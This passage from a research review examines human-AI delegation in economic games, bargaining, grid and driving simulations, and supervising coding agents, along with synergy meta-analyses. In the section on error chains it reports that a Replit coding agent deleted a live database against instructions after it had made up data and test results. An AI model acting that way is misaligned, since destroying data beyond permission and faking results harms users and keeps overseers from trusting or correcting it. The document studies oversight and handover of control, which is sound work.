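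The mixed groups offer some support for this explanation. Half their players were agents using rules from successful groups, yet the mixed groups did hardly better than the all-human ones. Giving half the players good rules was apparently not enough while the other half could still change their minds every round.

The benefit may have little to do with AI, however. The agents followed short, simple rules. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also describe work by de Melo and others, who found that people behaved more fairly when they acted through programmed agents than when they acted directly. People behaved just as fairly when they stated in advance what they would do in each situation, with no mention of an agent. The six relatives might therefore get the same benefit from standing orders at their banks.

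Delegation also made payoffs more unequal. Suppose three players choose the agent that always pays 4 and three choose the one that never pays. The group reaches 120 and its members keep 20 on average, as they would if everyone had paid 2 a round. But the three whose agents never paid keep 40 each, and the other three keep nothing. The success rate doesn't measure this inequality, which matters to a risk-averse person who doesn't know what the others will choose.

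Most people who delegated said they would rather play the game themselves next time, although those who had programmed their agents were more willing to delegate again. Fernández Domingos and colleagues attribute this to a wish to keep control, which fits the control premium that people show in decisions affecting only themselves. But a player who cares only about money could have the same preference. If the other five have committed to paying 110 in total, she can wait, pay the missing 10 and keep 30, whereas an agent that pays 2 in every round would leave her with 20. So each player may want everyone else to delegate while she stays flexible.

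People in the mixed groups also underestimated how much the agents contributed. In the groups that failed, 80% of the humans believed that humans had paid more, when the agents had paid slightly more. In successful groups, 48% believed this, although the agents had paid about 8% more. Most participants couldn't tell which players were agents, so they were probably relying on what they expected of agents in general.

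### A larger experiment

A later experiment found no such advantage for delegation. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) put 460 people into 115 groups of four. Each player again started with 40, but the target was 80 and a group that missed it had only a 50% chance of losing its remaining money. In some groups, players could pay 0, 2 or 4 in each round, and in others they could pay any whole number from 0 to 4. Participants who delegated programmed their own agents. All groups then played an unannounced second game, for which these participants could reprogram their agents.

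Attitudes to risk matter more at the lower risk level. If the other three players pay 20 each, the fourth can pay 20 and keep 20 for certain, or pay nothing and have an even chance of keeping 40 or nothing. Both options are worth 20 on average, so a risk-averse player should pay, while a selfish, risk-neutral player has no preference.

When players had five possible payments, 91% of human groups succeeded in each game, compared with about half of the groups that delegated. With three possible payments, success rates did not differ significantly. Across both versions of the first game, 37 of 44 human groups (84%) and 42 of 71 delegating groups (59%) reached the target.

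The people who delegated were no less generous than those who played for themselves, but they were less precise. They paid something in more rounds, and in the version with three possible payments their groups paid more in total. Delegating groups in that version paid an average of 92 in the first game, 12 more than they needed, yet some fell short. A group that pays 78 is as likely to lose its money as one that pays nothing, so small errors matter a great deal. Players who act for themselves can adjust when they see the account approaching 80, but an agent can do so only if its owner anticipated the situation.

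After failing in the first game, people who delegated raised their contributions in the second, whereas human groups that had failed paid less in the second game than those that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who delegate may see a low payment as a mistake rather than a betrayal. That is plausible, but only seven human groups failed in the first game, so there is little to compare. A delegating group that failed partly through bad luck would also tend to pay more the next time, whatever its members felt.

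The two experiments differ in group size, the chance of loss and, for some groups, the number of possible payments, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists whether delegating to AI makes people more cooperative as an open question. The relatives could combine the advantages of both arrangements by having their agents pay fixed shares early and checking the total themselves on the last day. Each might then wait for someone else to cover a shortfall, but the shortfall would probably be small.

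### A model of mistakes

People can make mistakes both when they play and when they instruct an agent. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, compared the consequences in a mathematical model. Each player follows one of five rules, which resemble the five ready-made agents, and the higher-earning rules spread as players imitate them. A player who acts for herself may make a mistake in any round. A player who programs an agent may enter any of its settings wrongly, and one who picks a ready-made agent may pick the wrong one. The agent then follows the rule it was given without error.

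Suppose each decision has a 5% chance of being a mistake. Someone who plays ten rounds herself has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of making at least one mistake, compared with 19% (1 − 0.95⁴) for someone who enters four settings and 5% for someone who picks an agent. But a mistake in one round directly affects only that round, while picking the wrong agent affects the whole game.

In the model, groups with agents succeed more often than groups without them as long as the chance of a mistake is below about 16% for programmed agents or about 45% for ready-made ones. This is mainly because even rare slips during play cause the rule of never paying to spread quickly. If players can choose whether to delegate, delegation prevails up to an error rate of about 9% for programmed agents and 38% for ready-made ones.

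These limits assume that people make mistakes equally often when playing and when instructing an agent. Programming a strategy for ten rounds is probably harder than choosing a single payment, and accounting for this would make delegation look worse. Apart from their mistakes, the human players in the model follow the same fixed rules as the agents. They can't notice that the account is 4 short in the last round and make up the difference, which real people seem to do well. The model also predicts that ready-made agents would be more popular than programmable ones, but participants in the 2022 experiment were more willing to delegate again if they had programmed their agents.

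### Bargaining with an adviser, a coach or a delegate

An agent in the collective-risk dilemma decides how much to give up for the group, while an agent in a negotiation has to find trades that make both sides better off. Zhu and colleagues ran a bargaining experiment with 81 groups of three players. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth the same to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours. Players took turns proposing swaps, three each, and the other two privately accepted or refused. If both accepted, one of them was chosen at random to make the trade.

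Zhu and colleagues scored each group by its share of the largest total gain that trading could have produced. Human groups without AI had reached 0.537 in an earlier study, and simulated groups of three AI agents reached 0.595. In the new experiment, all three members of a group had access to the same kind of help in each game, but could ignore it:

| Help available | Proposals made with AI | Combined gain per accepted AI-assisted proposal | Combined gain per accepted manual proposal | Change in group's score from human baseline |
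|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 54.9% | 3.20 | 2.68 | +0.006 |
| Coach | 43.4% | 2.90 | 2.75 | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 48.5% | 3.29 | 3.11 | +0.084 |

The benefit of the Delegate is uncertain. If access to it made no difference, a change at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.033). But Zhu and colleagues compared three kinds of help with the baseline, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a change by chance. After they corrected for this, p rose to 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. The estimate is also larger than the entire 0.058 gap between human groups and AI groups, even though people used the Delegate for fewer than half of their proposals. The standard error is 0.040, so the true effect could easily be half the estimate.

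Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the kinds of help to a "human filter". Players who asked the Advisor for a proposal changed it 29.4% of the time. They made the trade smaller in 49.1% of those cases and larger in 37.1%, removing 0.58 chips on average. Proposals made with AI involved about 12 or 13 chips, compared with about 10 when people worked alone, so the edits moved offers towards the cautious trades that people usually make. The Coach had even less influence. Only 30.5% of its users changed a proposal after receiving feedback, and when responding to someone else's offer, they kept their original decision 96% of the time, even when the Coach recommended the opposite.

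But the edits can't explain much of the Delegate's advantage. Accepted proposals that players made with the Advisor, including edited ones, created almost as much value as the Delegate's, and there were nearly as many of them (158 and 160). The difference was larger for proposals that people made without AI, which created 3.11 in Delegate games and 2.68 in Advisor games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's offers improved the whole market, perhaps by encouraging other players to make better ones, but players in Advisor games saw similar offers and didn't improve. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that better bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves when the alternative was the Delegate.

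### Were the edits risk-averse?

Zhu and colleagues write that players changed the AI's suggestions to fit "risk-averse social norms". Their surveys asked about trust, confidence, experience, satisfaction, mental effort and preferred kind of help, but not about attitudes to risk. The main evidence is therefore the edits, which are mixed, since players made about 14% of the Advisor's proposals smaller and 11% larger.

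A smaller trade isn't necessarily safer, either, because a player knows what each chip is worth to her and can avoid offering a trade that loses her money. Her main risk is that both other players will refuse. Suppose a large trade would gain her 2 and has a 40% chance of acceptance, while a small one would gain her 1 and has a 70% chance. The large trade is worth 0.8 on average and the small one 0.7, so choosing the small one could be a sign of risk aversion. But if she thinks the large trade has only a 30% chance of acceptance, it is worth 0.6 to her, and a risk-neutral player would also choose the small one. Unless researchers know what players expected, they can't tell whether a player who chose the small trade was avoiding risk or just thought the large one was unlikely to be accepted.

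Other motives could have the same effect. The earlier study attributed people's modest trades partly to a fairness norm, such as swapping one chip for one chip. Players may also have distrusted the AI, since the instructions deliberately didn't mention how well it played. Those who trusted AI more beforehand used it more. Zhu and colleagues consider algorithm aversion the simplest explanation for players' preference for the Advisor.

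Time pressure may also explain some of the Delegate's advantage. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the AI took over ten seconds on average to reply. With the Advisor or the Coach, players had to read the reply and decide in the remaining time, while the Delegate acted without them. A fairer test would stop the clock while the AI replied. It would also include new human-only groups, because the baseline groups played at a different time, although with the same recruitment rules and pay. If risk aversion caused the edits, the players who were most cautious in separate lotteries should reduce trade sizes the most in that test.

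Individual earnings may also help explain why more players preferred the Advisor (44%) than the Delegate (19%). In games with the Delegate, players who never used it for a proposal earned 0.218 of the largest possible group gain, and those who used it earned 0.201. The non-users may have been better bargainers. But if a player can do just as well without delegating while others delegate, she has little financial reason to give up control, even if the group would gain.

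### When the other person knows

The players in the bargaining game couldn't see who was using AI. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when players can. In the main experiment, 2,905 people played five two-player games for real money. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide on behalf of one player. In some pairs it took over at random, and in others that player chose whether to delegate. The other player either made one decision for facing a human and another for facing ChatGPT, or made a single decision without knowing which she faced.

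People treated ChatGPT worse in all five games, although a human would receive the money it earned:

| Game | Partner's decision | Facing a human | Facing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trusted the other player with money | 74% | 62% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated, although defecting pays more | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt | Chose the option that pays best if both choose it | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination | Chose the most popular option, to match the other player | 69% | 60% |
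| Ultimatum | Average offer, which the other player could refuse | 4.81 | 4.53 |

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), simulates the payoffs from these decisions. Expected payoffs fell by 6% overall when people faced ChatGPT, with declines ranging from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game.

Caution may explain some of this. Trusting someone with money is risky because the outcome depends on what they do, and participants rated AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than humans. But people also returned less money in the trust game when ChatGPT had made the choice to trust them, an average of 2.35 instead of 2.55. A player deciding how much to return faces no risk, so neither risk aversion nor ambiguity aversion can explain that drop. Participants also said they cared less about equality when AI was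 deciding for the other person.

Participants also made less generous decisions when ChatGPT had taken over at random, so they weren't simply punishing people for delegating. Letting the owner tailor ChatGPT to her personality through seven questions, such as "selfishness or altruism", didn't help.

When partners couldn't tell whether they faced ChatGPT, their decisions were about as favourable as those of people who knew they faced a human. They knew the other player could delegate and expected it to happen often. People delegated 41% of their decisions when the partner wouldn't know and 38% when the partner would know.

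These results are compatible with the earlier experiments, because the other players were in a different position. In the collective-risk groups that delegated, everyone used an agent and nobody could respond until the game was over. In the bargaining game, people responded to offers without knowing who had made them. Dvorak and colleagues instead measured how people respond when they know the other side has delegated. Zhu and colleagues warn that the benefits of their Delegate might disappear if players knew about it, and Dvorak and colleagues' results make that seem more likely.

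Secrecy may not be the answer, though, because the partners who knew about ChatGPT also made two decisions side by side, one for a human and one for the AI, while the others made only one. Making both decisions together may have encouraged them to treat the human and the AI differently. Telling each participant in a new experiment about just one kind of partner would show how much of the loss comes from disclosure and how much from the comparison.

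## Programs that decide whether the human or the AI acts

In most of the experiments so far, people decided whether to delegate, and they often misjudged who would do better. A program can decide instead. Fügener and colleagues' image classifier, for example, passed the images it was uncertain about to people. In "learning to defer", a program learns from past cases when to answer and when to pass a case to a human expert, based on both its own accuracy and the expert's. David Madras and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed it further in 2020. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends it to experts who change over time, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) to experts who have too many cases to handle.

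Learning to defer usually treats each case separately. That suits reading X-rays better than driving, because whoever takes over driving starts with the car's speed and position as the last driver left them. The program also has to decide how often to reconsider who should be in control.

In *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2023), a "manager" program chose at every move between two simulated team members crossing a grid. Members moved one, two or three cells at a time, and some often went the wrong way. Each move also carried a penalty, which in one version was 1 for a member that moved one cell and 7 for a member that moved three. Covering six open cells then brought a total penalty of 6 with the slow member and 14 with the fast one, so the manager had to weigh penalties against speed. It learned to earn more reward than a manager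 that chose at random.

A real driver could hardly hand over control and take it back at every move, so in later work the same researchers had the manager leave one member in charge until the team got too close to danger.

### A manager that waits for trouble

In the 2024 study, Fuchs and colleagues again used a grid, with walls and with failure cells that end the attempt. They first trained the team members separately. A member gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step, 10 for hitting a wall and 20 for entering a failure cell. On top of this came the distance penalties described earlier, which differed between members. Fuchs and colleagues then formed pairs from members with four levels of caution, from none to high, and put a manager in charge of each pair:

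1. The manager chooses one of the two members at the start.
2. That member moves until it comes within a set distance of a failure cell, such as one step.
3. The manager looks at where the team is and chooses again. It can keep the same member.
4. The chosen member continues until it triggers another decision, reaches the goal or enters a failure cell.

An intervention occurs each time the manager has to choose again. The manager receives no information between interventions and has no access to the points the members learned from. Similarly, a supervisor can see that a human driver is too close to another car but not how he weighs speed against safety.

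The manager learns from a reward at the end of each attempt:

success: 1 − tanh(ν × number of interventions)

failure: −tanh(ν × number of interventions)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so the penalty for interventions never reaches 1 and every success earns more than every failure. The number ν sets how quickly the penalty grows. If ν is 0.1, a success earns 0.90 after one intervention, 0.54 after five and 0.24 after ten.

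Over many attempts, the manager learns the value of choosing each member in each cell where it has to decide. If s is the current cell and d is the member, that value is

Q(s, d) = Σ P(s′ | s, d) × [R + γV(s′)].

The sum covers every cell s′ where the manager might next have to decide or the attempt might end. P(s′ | s, d) is the chance that member d gets the team to s′, R is any reward received on arrival, and V(s′) is the value of the best choice available from there. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The manager picks the member with the higher Q, so it compares members by where they tend to take the team next and doesn't need a model of why they go there.

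### Near-optimal scores

Fuchs and colleagues scored each attempt by adding the number of interventions to the number of steps, so a lower score is better. In the main example, a very cautious member takes 18 steps through a maze because it detours around a failure cell in the middle. A bolder member passes right beside that cell and takes 14 steps. If the manager's trigger distance is one step, the shorter route causes one intervention and scores 15, which is still better than the cautious member's 18.

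They tested six kinds of team in three grids with four trigger distances, running 50 attempts for each combination. For comparison, they calculated the best score that any route could achieve. The average score matched the best possible one in 38 of the 72 combinations and came within one point of it in another 18. The maze was the hardest grid:

| Caution of the two members | Trigger distance 0 | Trigger distance 1 | Trigger distance 2 | Trigger distance 3 |
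|---|---|---|---|---|
| None and high | 15.0 | 15.4 | 18.9 | 21.8 |
| Medium and high | 17.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| Best possible score | 14.0 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 |

At a trigger distance of one, the team with medium and high caution scored 17, when the best possible score was 15. Both members were more cautious than the manager, so neither would take the shorter route, and the manager couldn't make them. Similarly, if a company's travel staff and its booking agent all insist on refundable fares, the travel office will pay extra for flexibility however often it switches between them.

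The scores get worse from left to right mainly because a manager with a larger trigger distance intervenes more often, even when the team takes the same route. A higher score in the last column doesn't mean the team was in more danger.

Of the 38 perfect scores, 18 came from a grid of hallways in which all six teams had identical scores at every trigger distance. The manager's choice of team member probably made no difference in that grid, so those 18 scores are weak evidence of its skill.

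In a third grid, the manager seems to have chosen badly at times. At a trigger distance of one, every team of two cautious members scored a perfect 8.0, which suggests that any of those members could have done so alone. Yet teams that paired a cautious member with one that had no caution averaged about 9.5. Fuchs and colleagues attribute some gaps of this kind to members getting briefly confused in cells they had rarely visited during training. The study has no human-alone or AI-alone baseline, so it can't show whether the manager made things worse.

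The manager's reward also differs from the score because it ignores the number of steps. A long route without interventions earns 1, and a short route with one intervention earns slightly less, so the manager should have preferred the cautious member in the maze. Its average of 15.4 with the first team shows that it mostly used the bolder member, which was better for the score but worse for the reward. Fuchs and colleagues don't explain this, so the good score is not clear evidence that the manager learned the behavior its reward was designed to produce.

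The study also provides more evidence about efficiency than safety, because every team member reached the goal in every test and the manager had no failures to prevent. All the members were programs, not people, and Fuchs and colleagues trained them in the same way but with different distance penalties.

### Two drivers with different blind spots

The same researchers' driving study, *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, does compare the team with each member alone. It simulates a car crossing or turning at a junction without traffic lights, while two other cars make little effort to avoid it. A simulated human driver and an AI driver follow the same rules for speeding up and braking, but they can fail to notice different things. For example, the human sees poorly beyond the headlights at night, and the AI tends to miss cars of a certain colour.

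The manager chooses again whenever the car goes too fast or gets too close to another car. Its reward is like the one in the grid study, but the causes of interventions have different weights: 5 for speeding, 20 for getting too close and 75 for a collision. Fuchs and colleagues measured success over 250 simulated trips.

When one driver was flawless and the other was not, the manager learned to rely on the flawless one and did about as well as that driver alone. Always using the better driver would give the same result without a manager.

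The manager was more useful when both drivers made mistakes. In one test with the night-blind human and the colour-blind AI, its success rate was over 54% higher than the better driver's for right turns and over 175% higher for left turns. It also beat a manager that chose at random, by over 110% for right turns and 187% for left turns. In the study's abstract, about 187% is the gain over the best solo driver, but in the detailed results it is the gain over the random manager.

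A gain of 175% means that the better driver completed at most 36% of the left turns alone, since no success rate can exceed 100%. The manager therefore helped most where both drivers were dangerously bad. Its success is still evidence of synergy between the two drivers, both of which were programs, because the manager could use the simulated human when a car of the wrong colour was in the headlights and the AI when a car was outside them.

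Delegation would be harder with real drivers, because the simulated human takes over instantly, while a person who has been reading needs time to look up and work out what is happening. The manager can also be triggered too late for its choice of driver to matter. A failure to brake may cause a collision several moments later, and once the cars are too close, neither driver may be able to prevent it. Fuchs and colleagues list experiments with real people as future work.

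### Errors that lead to more errors

A distance trigger works only if the program can measure how close the danger is. A coding agent may offer no such measure before a serious mistake, but its recent errors can serve as a warning. Yan and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent had already made up data and test results, which a supervisor could have treated as a reason to take back control.

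Yan and colleagues distinguish action errors, in which the agent does something that can't work or isn't allowed, from state errors, in which it has a false belief about the project. They found one of each in a coding session on Microsoft's Azure software. The agent first tried to open a script at the wrong address, although an earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already looked at the code containing that step.

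Their model assumes that each error temporarily raises the expected rate of further errors. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process and also use it for earthquakes, which tend to cause aftershocks. In words,

current error rate = background rate + what remains of the boost from each earlier error.

In symbols, the rate of errors of type i at time t is

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼ(t − s, e).

The background rate is μᵢ, and the sum covers every earlier error, where j is the error's type and s is the time it happened. The function φᵢⱼ gives the size of the boost, which shrinks as time passes and as the human's checking effort, e, increases.

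In the simulation, a project lasts eight units of time, with background rates of 0.35 state errors and 0.25 action errors per unit. Without checking, a state error immediately raises the rate of state errors to 0.75 and the rate of action errors to 0.35. One time unit later, less than a fifth of the increase remains. If a human checks at 90% of full effort, the rate of state errors rises only to 0.39.

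Adding up the boost over time shows how much damage one error does. In the long run, an unchecked error directly causes 0.5 further errors on average. Those cause another 0.25, and so on, for a total of

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

Preventing the chain would therefore remove about half of all errors in a long project, even if the agent's background rate stayed the same.

### How well past errors predict later ones

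In two sets of real agent records, models that used the history of errors predicted later errors better than models that did not. Yan and colleagues compared the models by the probability each assigned to the errors in held-out records.

In the coding sessions, the history improved predictions of when errors would occur by 10.0 units of log-likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). On average, the model with the history made the record about 1.2 times as probable for each of the 52 errors in the test. In the second set, the figure was about 1.15 times per failure. These improvements are modest, and a supervisor who knew the history still could not foresee most errors.

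The test on coding sessions also included few chains of errors. Of the 78 sessions, 49 had no errors and only eight had more than one, so 23 errors came after an earlier one. In a previous test with 26 sessions and 20 errors, the improvement was 1.9, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 6.5, so the true improvement could easily have been zero. Using the history also made the combined predictions of timing and type slightly worse for one of the five software projects.

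An experiment that Yan and colleagues cite gives better evidence that errors cause further errors, rather than just clustering in harder sessions. When researchers inserted mistakes into a language model's record of its earlier steps, its later steps became less accurate. This happened regardless of the language model's size, but not in versions that reasoned before answering. If newer agents reason in this way, their errors may spread less than Yan and colleagues assume in their model.

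### Taking control and giving it back

The simulated project has two modes. In one, the AI works alone with a minimal automatic check. In the other, a human directs the work with the AI's help and decides how carefully to check it. Human control costs more, but checking reduces the number of follow-on errors. A program decides how quickly control should change hands, and its score is

benefits − running costs − handover costs − (η/2) × volatility.

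The benefits depend on the project's quality during development and at the end. Volatility is the sum of squared changes in quality along the way, called quadratic variation. The weight η is 50 in the simulation, so an error that suddenly reduces quality by 0.3 incurs a volatility penalty of (50/2) × 0.3² = 2.25. Two separate drops of 0.15 would incur half that penalty.

For a benchmark program that knows everything about the simulated project, Yan and colleagues derive an exact rule for handovers:

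handover rate = (value of switching − value of staying − 0.20) / 0.30,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 4. "Value" here means the score the program can expect from that point on, and 0.20 is the fee for a handover. Suppose that several errors in a row make human control worth 0.5 more than AI control. The rate is then 1, and the human takes over after one time unit on average. If human control is worth at least 1.4 more, the rate reaches its maximum and the average wait falls to a quarter of a unit.

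The human keeps control for a while after the errors stop. As the boost from past errors fades, AI control becomes more attractive, but the program returns control to the AI only once AI control is worth at least 0.20 more than human control. When the difference is smaller, the program leaves control where it is, so that control doesn't pass back and forth whenever the two modes are about equally good.

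A real supervisor can't see the true error rates, so Yan and colleagues also trained a program to decide when to switch control without them. It observes the quality of the project, who is in control and a set of counters. Each error adds one to its counters, which decay at different speeds, so some record the last few moments and others a longer period. In an example run, the takeover rate rose after errors under AI control. During quiet periods under human control, the program reduced the checking effort and raised the rate of return to the AI.

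They ran 4,096 simulated projects for each starting point, with these average scores:

| Who decides | AI in control at the start | Human in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark program with full information | −93.26 | −94.23 |
| Trained program with error counters | −93.61 | −94.68 |
| Trained program without error counters | −94.95 | −97.22 |
| AI in control throughout | −98.13 | — |
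| Human in control throughout | — | −96.03 |

The program with error counters gained 4.519 over permanent AI control and 1.351 over permanent human control. The second gain is less secure, because Yan and colleagues tried eight combinations of training method and counters, and only this one beat permanent human control when the human started in charge. Without the counters, the same training method did worse than permanent human control.

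The best arrangement also depends heavily on how errors spread and what human work costs. When the AI started in control, the human was in control 46% of the time in the main simulation, 0.9% when follow-on effects were half as strong, and 74% when they were one and a half times as strong. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its usual level cut the human's share of the time from 76% to 14%. The same increase raised the average number of errors from 5.1 to 6.2 and the share of projects with at least three errors in quick succession from 37% to 57%.

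In the simulation, more dangerous agents sometimes made fewer errors. Tripling the strength of the follow-on effects, from half to one and a half times the usual level, reduced the average number of errors from 5.6 to 5.1, because the program kept the human in control for longer. Someone who compared only the error counts would conclude that the more dangerous agent was safer and might then supervise it less.

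The human's share also depends on who controls the project at the start. When Yan and colleagues quadrupled the handover fee, the human's share rose from 58% to 82% in projects that began under human control, but fell slightly, from 45% to 43%, in projects that began under AI control. A company should therefore consider more carefully who starts when the handover fee is high.

### What Yan and colleagues measured and what they assumed

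The records of real agents support only one part of the model:

| Part of the model | Basis |
|---|---|
| Earlier errors help predict later ones | Measured in two sets of agent records |
| Checking by a human reduces follow-on errors | Assumed, with some support from experiments in which feedback improved code repair |
| The supervisor learns of each error as soon as it happens | Assumed |
| Costs, losses, error rates and the weight on volatility | Chosen for the simulation |
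| Switching beats permanent human or AI control | Calculated from these assumptions |

Immediate detection is a demanding assumption. In the coding records, the researchers identified errors afterwards, sometimes using evidence that only became available later. A supervisor who notices an error late will take over late, when the error may already have caused others. Yan and colleagues suggest that such delays could make continuous supervision more valuable.

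The simulated human is also unusually obedient, because the program sets her checking effort as well as her hours. In the main simulation, her effort while in control averages about 90% of the maximum in projects that start under AI control and 81% in those that start under human control. Anthropic's paid testers became much less likely to refuse a dangerous command as the number of requests grew. If real supervisors tire in the same way, the benefit of human control would shrink during a long shift, and the program would have to account for that.

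Because handovers happen at random times, the program can't serve as an emergency stop. Even at the maximum handover rate, there is a 14% chance that the human hasn't taken over after half a time unit. Yan and colleagues say that critical errors may require an immediate override, which their model leaves out. They regard limits on what an agent can access as the first line of defence. For example, an agent without access to a company's live database can't delete it, however many errors it makes.

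### Risk aversion in software and in economics

Economists define risk aversion by choices between sure amounts and gambles, but the grid contains no gambles. Members always move in the direction they choose, so one that passes beside a failure cell cannot slip into it. A risk-averse person who knew this would take the 14-step route, just as a risk-neutral person would. If members could slip, even a risk-neutral person might prefer the 18-step route. The detour lowers the score by 4 points, and a slip would lower it by about 120 (the 20-point penalty plus the 100 points missed by not reaching the goal), so the detour would be worthwhile if the chance of slipping were above about 3%.

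The manager can favor a gamble over certain success. Its average reward is the chance of success minus the average penalty for interventions. With ν at 0.1, certain success with ten interventions earns 0.24, while an even chance of success or failure, with one intervention either way, earns 0.40 on average. The manager would therefore accept a 50% chance of failure to avoid nine interventions. A smaller ν would reduce this risk-taking.

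It is also risk-seeking about the number of interventions, because each one adds less to the penalty than the one before. If success is certain, an even chance of 0 or 20 interventions earns 0.52 on average, more than twice the reward for exactly 10. Dietvorst and Bharti found the same pattern in people's reactions to forecasting errors.

Yan and colleagues' penalty is closer to the economic idea. The formula for a certainty equivalent subtracts half a person's risk aversion times the variance of the final payoff, and their score subtracts half of η times the volatility along the way. The two penalties treat risk the same way if a project's quality changes only through independent random shocks that average zero, because its expected volatility then equals the variance of its final quality.

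The volatility penalty can be large even when changes cancel out. Suppose a project's quality suddenly falls by 0.3 and later jumps back by 0.3. The final result is the same as if nothing had happened, but the penalty is 25 × (0.3² + 0.3²) = 4.5, about as much as the whole gain from switching control instead of leaving the AI permanently in charge. A client who pays for the finished product might not care about such fluctuations.

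The penalty also fails to reflect risk aversion when errors cluster. One agent might make exactly one error in every project, while another makes two errors in half of its projects and none in the rest. If each error reduces quality by 0.3, both agents lose 0.3 per project on average, and the penalty for these losses averages 2.25 for both. But a risk-averse client should prefer the first agent, because it always loses 0.3, while the second loses either nothing or 0.6. The model penalises clusters only indirectly, by making quality fluctuate more when the error rate is high.

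The weight on volatility, η, has a large effect on the results. Even if checking prevented every follow-on error, the background errors and ordinary fluctuations in the simulation would lower the score by at least 64 points on average, about two-thirds of the size of the final scores. Yan and colleagues say η expresses the decision-maker's attitude to risk, but they chose its value themselves. A client who cares less about fluctuations should probably leave the AI in control for longer, and a program trained with η at 50 would put a human in charge, at her expense, more often than she would want.

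## Comparing the team with the human alone and the AI alone

Yan and colleagues compared their switching program with permanent human control and with permanent AI control. Few experiments with real people include both comparisons. Of the 451 experiments on generative AI that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in October 2026, only 54 measured how well the AI did alone.

### What each comparison can show

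Suppose a person and an AI each work through the same 100 cases. The person is right on 80 and the AI on 85, and both are right on 70:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 70 | 10 |
| Human wrong | 15 | 5 |

With perfect delegation, the team would get 95 of 100 cases right, because the human and the AI are both wrong on only five. The AI alone gets 85 right, so synergy can add at most ten.

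Delegation affects the result only in the 25 cases where either the human or the AI is right, but not both. Always choosing the AI gets 15 of these right, so a team needs at least 16 for synergy, but only 11 to beat the human alone. Choosing by coin toss gets 12.5 right on average, for a total of 82.5. A team can therefore show augmentation even if it delegates at random.

The possible synergy also depends on how much the two parties' errors overlap. If the AI were right on all 80 cases that the person gets right, perfect delegation would give 85 correct answers, the same as the AI alone. If both were right on only 65 of the same cases, perfect delegation would give 100. These limits apply to delegation, where one party's answer is final, but two parties who discuss a case may solve one that both would get wrong alone.

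The relevant baseline depends on the available alternatives. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, a hospital mainly needs to know whether doctors do better with the AI than without it. If the hospital could let the AI decide, it also needs to know whether the team does better than the AI alone.

The AI-alone baseline can also show why a team does badly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors scored 76% on written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, which suggests that the doctors didn't get or use what it could have told them. A hospital that saw only the doctors' scores might conclude instead that GPT-4 had little to offer.

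### Putting experiments on one scale

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. Since one experiment may measure accuracy and another speed, researchers need a common unit, and a popular choice is Hedges' g:

g = J × (team's mean − baseline's mean) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation usually describes how much scores vary from person to person. J corrects for small experiments' tendency to exaggerate differences, and is approximately 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants. Suppose 20 people with an AI average 86 points and 20 people without it average 80, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The difference is 0.6 standard deviations and J is 0.98, so g is 0.59. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

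A large g can mean that the AI helped a lot or that the participants' scores varied little. For example, the same gain of six points would have a g of about 1.2 if the scores had a standard deviation of 5. Someone deciding whether to use a team therefore can't tell from g alone how much money or how many errors the team saved.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, calculated the effect size g for 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported results for the human alone, the AI alone and the team. On average, teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

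However, teams achieved synergy, meaning they were more accurate than the better of the human alone and the AI alone, in 140 of 315 comparisons on decision tasks (44%). An estimated 97.7% of the variation in synergy between results reflected real differences rather than sampling error (the I² statistic), so the average is a poor predictor for any particular team.

### Why it matters who is better alone

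Much of the variation depended on who was better at the task. The average g for synergy was −0.54 when the AI was better alone and 0.46 when the human was. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* gives an example of each. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. For photographs of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

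Thomas Malone explains the pattern by suggesting that people who are better than the AI are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. That may be true, but the pattern could arise without it. People usually start from their own answer and sometimes change it after seeing the AI's. If most of the changes are improvements, the team does somewhat better than the human alone. This counts as synergy if the human was better than the AI, but if the AI was much better, the team still does worse than the AI alone.

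The results against humans alone fit this simpler account. AI help improved people's performance more when the AI was better than the human (0.74) than when the human was better (0.40). A better AI improves the team, but it also raises the level of performance the team must exceed to show synergy.

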